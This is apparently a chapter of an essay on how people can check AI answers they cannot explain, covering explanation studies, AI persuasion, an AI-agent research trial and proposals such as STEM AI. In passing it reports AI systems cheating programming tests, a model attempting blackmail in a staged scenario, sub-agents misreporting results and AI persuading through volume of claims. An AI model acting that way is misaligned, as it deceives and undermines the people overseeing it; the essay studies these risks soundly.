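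The approach would avoid part of the problem with formal goals, because it compares a new case with ordinary ones instead of with a specification. But people still have to choose the ordinary cases and make sure that the system was right about them. If a diagnostic network had learned from records that left out one group's cases, it would go on overlooking such cases for the same reason as usual, so the approach would not flag the error.

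## What the cases share, and which uses of AI can be checked

Lean cannot check whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a bill is wise. The eight cases show what other ways of checking people have used, and where they had none.

| Case | Did people learn the skill? | Could someone justify a single answer? | Did anyone find the mechanism? | Could anyone verify answers independently? | What went wrong |
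|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Yes, though full skill took years | Often, once researchers had found the cue | In part, by inferring the cues | Yes, from the bird or the patient's later health | Experts left out steps and made up reasons |
| Go engines | In part, by studying the engine's moves | Only where the winning lines were short | No | Mostly, by playing games out | Engines lost encircled groups |
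| AlphaZero's chess concepts | A little: 24 of 52 puzzles, up from 13 | Yes, to a grandmaster | In part | Only by comparison with AlphaZero's choice | Nobody could put the concepts clearly into words |
| Retinas and X-rays | In part for sex, not for race | No | No | Yes, from patients' records | Maps of what mattered looked the same for a meaningless network |
| Language models' self-reports | Nobody tried | Yes, for a sum | In part, for about a quarter of prompts | Yes, for sums and planted hints | Models described methods they had not used |
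| Physics debates | Nobody tried | Often not | Nobody looked | Yes, but not by the judge | Neither debater could find the false step |
| Protocols and checkable writing | Nobody tried | Yes, for school maths and texts that debaters could quote | Nobody looked | Yes, from known answers | The methods did not cover learned shortcuts |
| Machine-written proofs | Hardly | To Lean, but to few people | No | Yes, where a Lean proof existed | Papers without Lean proofs contained errors |

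Except in some very small networks, nobody found the whole mechanism in any of these cases. People could still rely on many of the answers because they could check them independently of the system. They could cut open a chick, look up a patient's sex, play a game to the end or run Lean's kernel. The judge in the physics debates had no such check, and longer arguments did not make up for its absence.

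The table probably makes checking look easier than it usually is, because researchers mostly chose tasks with known answers. They could not have measured much otherwise.

### When explanations help people catch errors

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only if she can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation is faithful.

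Fok and Weld give the example of a program that reports that a maze has a way through. If the program highlights a path, a person can trace it in seconds. If it lists the features of the maze that most influenced its answer, the person still has to solve the maze. Fok and Weld compare the path to the evidence that makes NP problems easy to check. As with those problems, the evidence may only help confirm that a solution exists, because a highlighted path that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no way through.

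Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly listed the features or words that had influenced the system. The combination did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the answer and the system's confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, knowing how the experiments had come out.

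Explanations can also raise accuracy without anyone catching an error. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 70 per cent. If she accepts half of the system's answers at random and otherwise uses her own judgement, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. An explanation that persuades her to accept nine in ten, still at random, raises this to 88 per cent. Accepting every answer would raise it to 90 per cent, but then nobody would be checking the system.

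Researchers therefore need to look at right and wrong answers separately, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati did in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed them a language model's answers to very hard entrance-exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

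| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| A case for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| A case for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided case really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not quite support this, because the full reasoning also helped people recognise right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share accepted, from 54 to 47 per cent, could easily be chance. People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever explanation they saw. They most often called the one-sided case helpful, although the group that saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

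People find errors much more reliably when they can follow every step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in short solutions, most of them about four steps long, and asked 50 people to find them. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and saw an error in only 7.7 per cent of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which put a plan before the solution, they found 57 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19 per cent of the correct solutions. Interactive layouts may work better than plain text. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked solutions faster and more accurately when they could click through the steps.

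Original documents help too. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on a system's verdicts about factual claims, and let them open the texts behind each verdict. Participants found these texts the most useful source, whatever type of explanation they were given. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the type of explanation did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong verdicts.

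A doctor looking at an X-ray has no such text to open. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a trial with 457 clinicians in which a biased program lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and its explanations did not help them notice the bias. Results vary between tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people given explanations were the most likely to overrule the system's errors on one task and seemingly the least likely on another, though the second result could be due to chance.

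### Persuasion without proof

An explanation that nobody can check may still change people's minds, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a political proposal, had them discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and asked again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics as a group and had been paid to prepare. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with an AI system raised it by 21 pence.

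The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from making more factual claims. It typically made about 37 in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had made things up.

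Unlike Go professionals, the debaters gained little from studying the machine that beat them, but they had only two four-hour sessions with it. Most of the AI systems' effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but this fading would not help a checker who has to approve an answer the same day.

The participants were giving opinions on policy, so the results do not show that an AI system could talk a trained checker into accepting a false proof. They suggest that a checker should not judge a case by how convincing it feels, and that limiting its length may protect her. An opponent may also help, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that lying convincingly is harder for language models than refuting a lie. But that study used subjective questions, and it leaves open whether the pattern will hold for much more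 capable systems.

### Five questions about a use of AI

Anyone who wants to rely on a skill that nobody can explain can ask five questions about the task:

- Can someone test the result cheaply, without relying on the system? Lean and the chess endgame tables make this possible.
- Does accurate feedback arrive soon? Kahneman and Klein made this a condition for trusting human intuition, and a learning machine needs it for the same reason.
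- Are there few enough steps to check? If nobody can test the result, somebody has to check the argument for it, and the physics arguments were too long.
- Can people undo a mistake? If they can, they may be able to try the answer and see what happens.
- Could the system gain by misleading the checker? It could if its training rewards approval rather than correct answers, or if it has acquired aims that a false answer would serve.

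The answers do not simply add up to a score, because one reliable test that is easy to run can be enough, as when Lean checks a proof. But if a system could gain by misleading people, its explanations and past successes are weaker evidence, and people need tests it cannot influence.

| Use | Cheap independent test? | Quick, accurate feedback? | Few enough steps? | Can people undo an error? | Could the system gain by misleading? |
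|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Yes, by playing on | Yes | Seldom | Yes, in the next game | Hardly, since the rules decide who wins |
| Formal mathematics | Yes, with Lean | Yes | Yes, for a program | Yes, by withdrawing the result | Hardly, once someone has read the statement |
| Software with tests | For the cases that someone tests | Yes, for those cases | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, by passing the tests without doing the task |
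| Diagnosis | For some diseases | Often late or wrong | Seldom | Not always | Yes, if training rewards doctors' approval |
| AI research | For the code, not for the value of the idea | After months | Sometimes | Usually, until others build on it | Yes, with impressive but weak results |
| Drafting laws | No | After years | For the wording, not its combined effects | Slowly | Yes |
| Long-range policy | No | After decades, if ever | No | Often not | Yes |

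AI's answers in games and formal mathematics can be checked well because a fixed rule decides whether they are right, and persuasion can't change the result. Even so, the blind spots of Go engines show that a system can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose to one that sets out to exploit its weaknesses.

Software tests take little time and effort, but they cover only the inputs that someone tries. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. Developers can usually restore the previous version of a faulty program, but they cannot take back data it has leaked. Tests offer the least protection against a system that has learned to pass them by cheating, as OpenAI's model did on its programming tasks.

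How easily a hospital can check diagnostic software depends largely on the disease. A biopsy can show within days whether a lump is cancer, so the hospital can test the software by its results, much as London proposed. Other conditions take years to become apparent, and by then the patient may have had the wrong treatment.

### AI agents that can build experiments but misjudge them

AI research combines work that is easy to test with judgements that are hard to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built on. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000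 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. Members of the teams that wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the teams' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few ways to detect the change in the data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

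Recognising that a line of research is failing takes longer than the few seconds a developer needs to see that a program has crashed. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

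They found no sign that the agents had tried to deceive anyone. The agents' assistant programs misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. A second run on one of the questions, using a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol), failed in similar ways, and the researchers plan to test newer models. Better agents may well overcome these faults, but judging their work will still take a lot of effort if, as here, it requires people who have already spent months on the same question.

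### Laws and long-range policy

Nobody can test a bill before it becomes law. When Robert Moses wrote legislation that gave him sweeping powers, legislators could read every word and still missed its effects. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that expert lawyers would have to check the whole text of a law drafted by a language model before it could be trusted. That would be very costly even for a single training example.

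Reading each clause may not be enough either, because the harm may come from a combination of clauses that look harmless separately. A law with 200 clauses contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. An opposing system could save the lawyers most of this work by pointing to a suspect pair, but they would still have to decide whether it was dangerous, which depends on how courts will read it years later. The system also might not be able to find the pair, as in the physics debates.

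A parliament can repeal a bad law, but an official who has gained power from it will be well placed to resist the repeal. One precaution would be to give machine-drafted laws an expiry date, so that a bad one lapses unless parliament votes to keep it.

Even this would achieve little for long-range policy. Suppose a system recommends an energy plan for the next 40 years. When the results come in, nobody will know how another plan would have turned out. People could test the system on forecasts for the next six months, but success at these would be weak evidence that it can predict the distant future, which Tetlock's experts could not predict. A minister would have to judge the plan mainly by the arguments for it, and a system that out-argues champion debaters could make a persuasive case for a bad plan. It would be safer to have such a system list options and point out errors in people's own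 plans, because people can check many of those points one by one.

### Skill that nobody can measure

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim describes the risk that people will reject a right answer because it is better than their own. This is the opposite of the risk discussed so far, that they might accept a wrong one.

He starts with chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have measured a program's strength by grading its moves. By the late 1990s they no longer could, because the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Programmers could still rank the engines by having them play each other, and without such contests nobody would have known how much stronger the engines had become.

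Medicine has few contests of this kind. Suppose that radiologists find 100 cancers in a set of scans, and a new program finds those and 50 more that no human can see. If the hospital scores the program against the radiologists' readings, it will count the 50 extra cancers as false alarms. A weaker program that flags only the 100 known cases will get a perfect score. Training a program on these scores will teach it to ignore the extra cancers.

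The hospital could discover its mistake by following the 50 patients until their cancers became visible, although Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. A system's treatment recommendations are harder to check, because doctors will not prescribe a drug they consider harmful to the patient, and so will never see whether it would have worked. A clinical trial could show whether it works, but doctors would need some reason to think the drug is safe before starting one.

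Outcomes can also hide a difference in skill between two systems. Manheim thinks self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than people do. But as long as the cars keep to the speed limit, nobody can tell one that drives slightly better than a person from one that could drive safely at twice the speed.

He expects mathematics to be an exception, since people can check a rigorous proof that no human could have found. In many other fields, a superhuman skill would be most valuable where it disagrees with experts, but a test based on their opinions would count every such disagreement as an error.

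### Confining powerful systems to technical work

If mathematics is much easier to check than policy, developers could try to keep the most powerful systems out of human affairs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes such a plan, called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. A system that had little information about people should be much less able to trick them.

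Hubinger sees several weaknesses. The system might build other systems that do think about the outside world. It could not help researchers make AI safer, because that work requires thinking about people. It might also produce powerful technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build but no easier to control. Still, he thinks advances such as cures for major diseases could be worth more than anything a general system would offer.

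However, technical subjects are not always easy to check. A theorem in Lean passes all five questions, but a new material or drug needs experiments, and harmful side effects may take years to appear. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at a technical task. Developers have not followed the plan either. Models such as Claude, which now write proofs, were trained on enormous amounts of human writing and contain a great deal of information about people.

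A more practical version would restrict how a system is used instead of what it knows. People could let a general model write proofs, and accept only those that the proof assistant Lean had checked against a statement they had read. It would hardly matter how persuasive the model was, because persuasiveness has no effect on Lean's check. This protects people only while they stick to the rule. Someone who also asks the model which theorems would be most useful, or what to build with them, is taking advice that Lean cannot check.

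Hubinger discusses a related idea, Chris Olah's microscope AI. Researchers would train a system to make predictions, study what it had learned and leave all decisions to people. The retina study and AlphaZero's chess lessons are small versions of this. In both, people learned something real, but only a small part of what the best systems could do.

### Relying on a long record of success

Some people would say this checking is unnecessary once a system has been right often enough. Passengers board aircraft without understanding how they fly, and Alex John London made a similar argument for medical software.

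Whether a system's record is good enough to rely on depends on how many mistakes people can tolerate. If a system has made 1,000 decisions without an error, its true error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. That rate may be excellent for one doctor, but a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still be wrong 30 times a day. If one mistake could cause a disaster, the error-free record would need to cover many times the number of decisions that people plan to leave to the system.

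The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble old ones and that somebody would have noticed any errors. Self-driving cars nearly meet both conditions, since most journeys are similar and accidents are hard to overlook. A diagnostic program at a new hospital may not meet the first condition, and advice on long-range policy meets neither.

If a system could gain by misleading people, its good record may be much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. An employee who plans to steal once, when the sum is large enough, has a perfect record until then. In the staged scenario described earlier, Claude never attempted blackmail until researchers suppressed its suspicion that the situation was a test. So a record from test conditions may not predict how a system will behave in real ones.

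Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that there is a limit to trust even without deception. They consider a system A that examines a computer program and answers that it always stops, that it does not, or that A does not know. They then construct a program G, whose input is another program P together with a record of A examining P:

1. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer that P always stops, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output.
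2. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A never makes a mistake, G always stops, because it runs P only after A has answered that P stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, by proving that G always stops. A can never answer that G stops, because someone could then give G its own code and the record of that answer as input, and G would have to return something different from what it returns.

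The proof applies whether trust in the system comes from theory or from a long record. But its definitions are strict. Trusting a system means assuming that it is never wrong, and a single unsolved problem places it below human level. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that weaker but still useful versions of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning may be compatible. A hospital that wants software that makes fewer errors than its doctors does not need a system that is never wrong, and the theorem is no reason for the hospital to ignore a good record.
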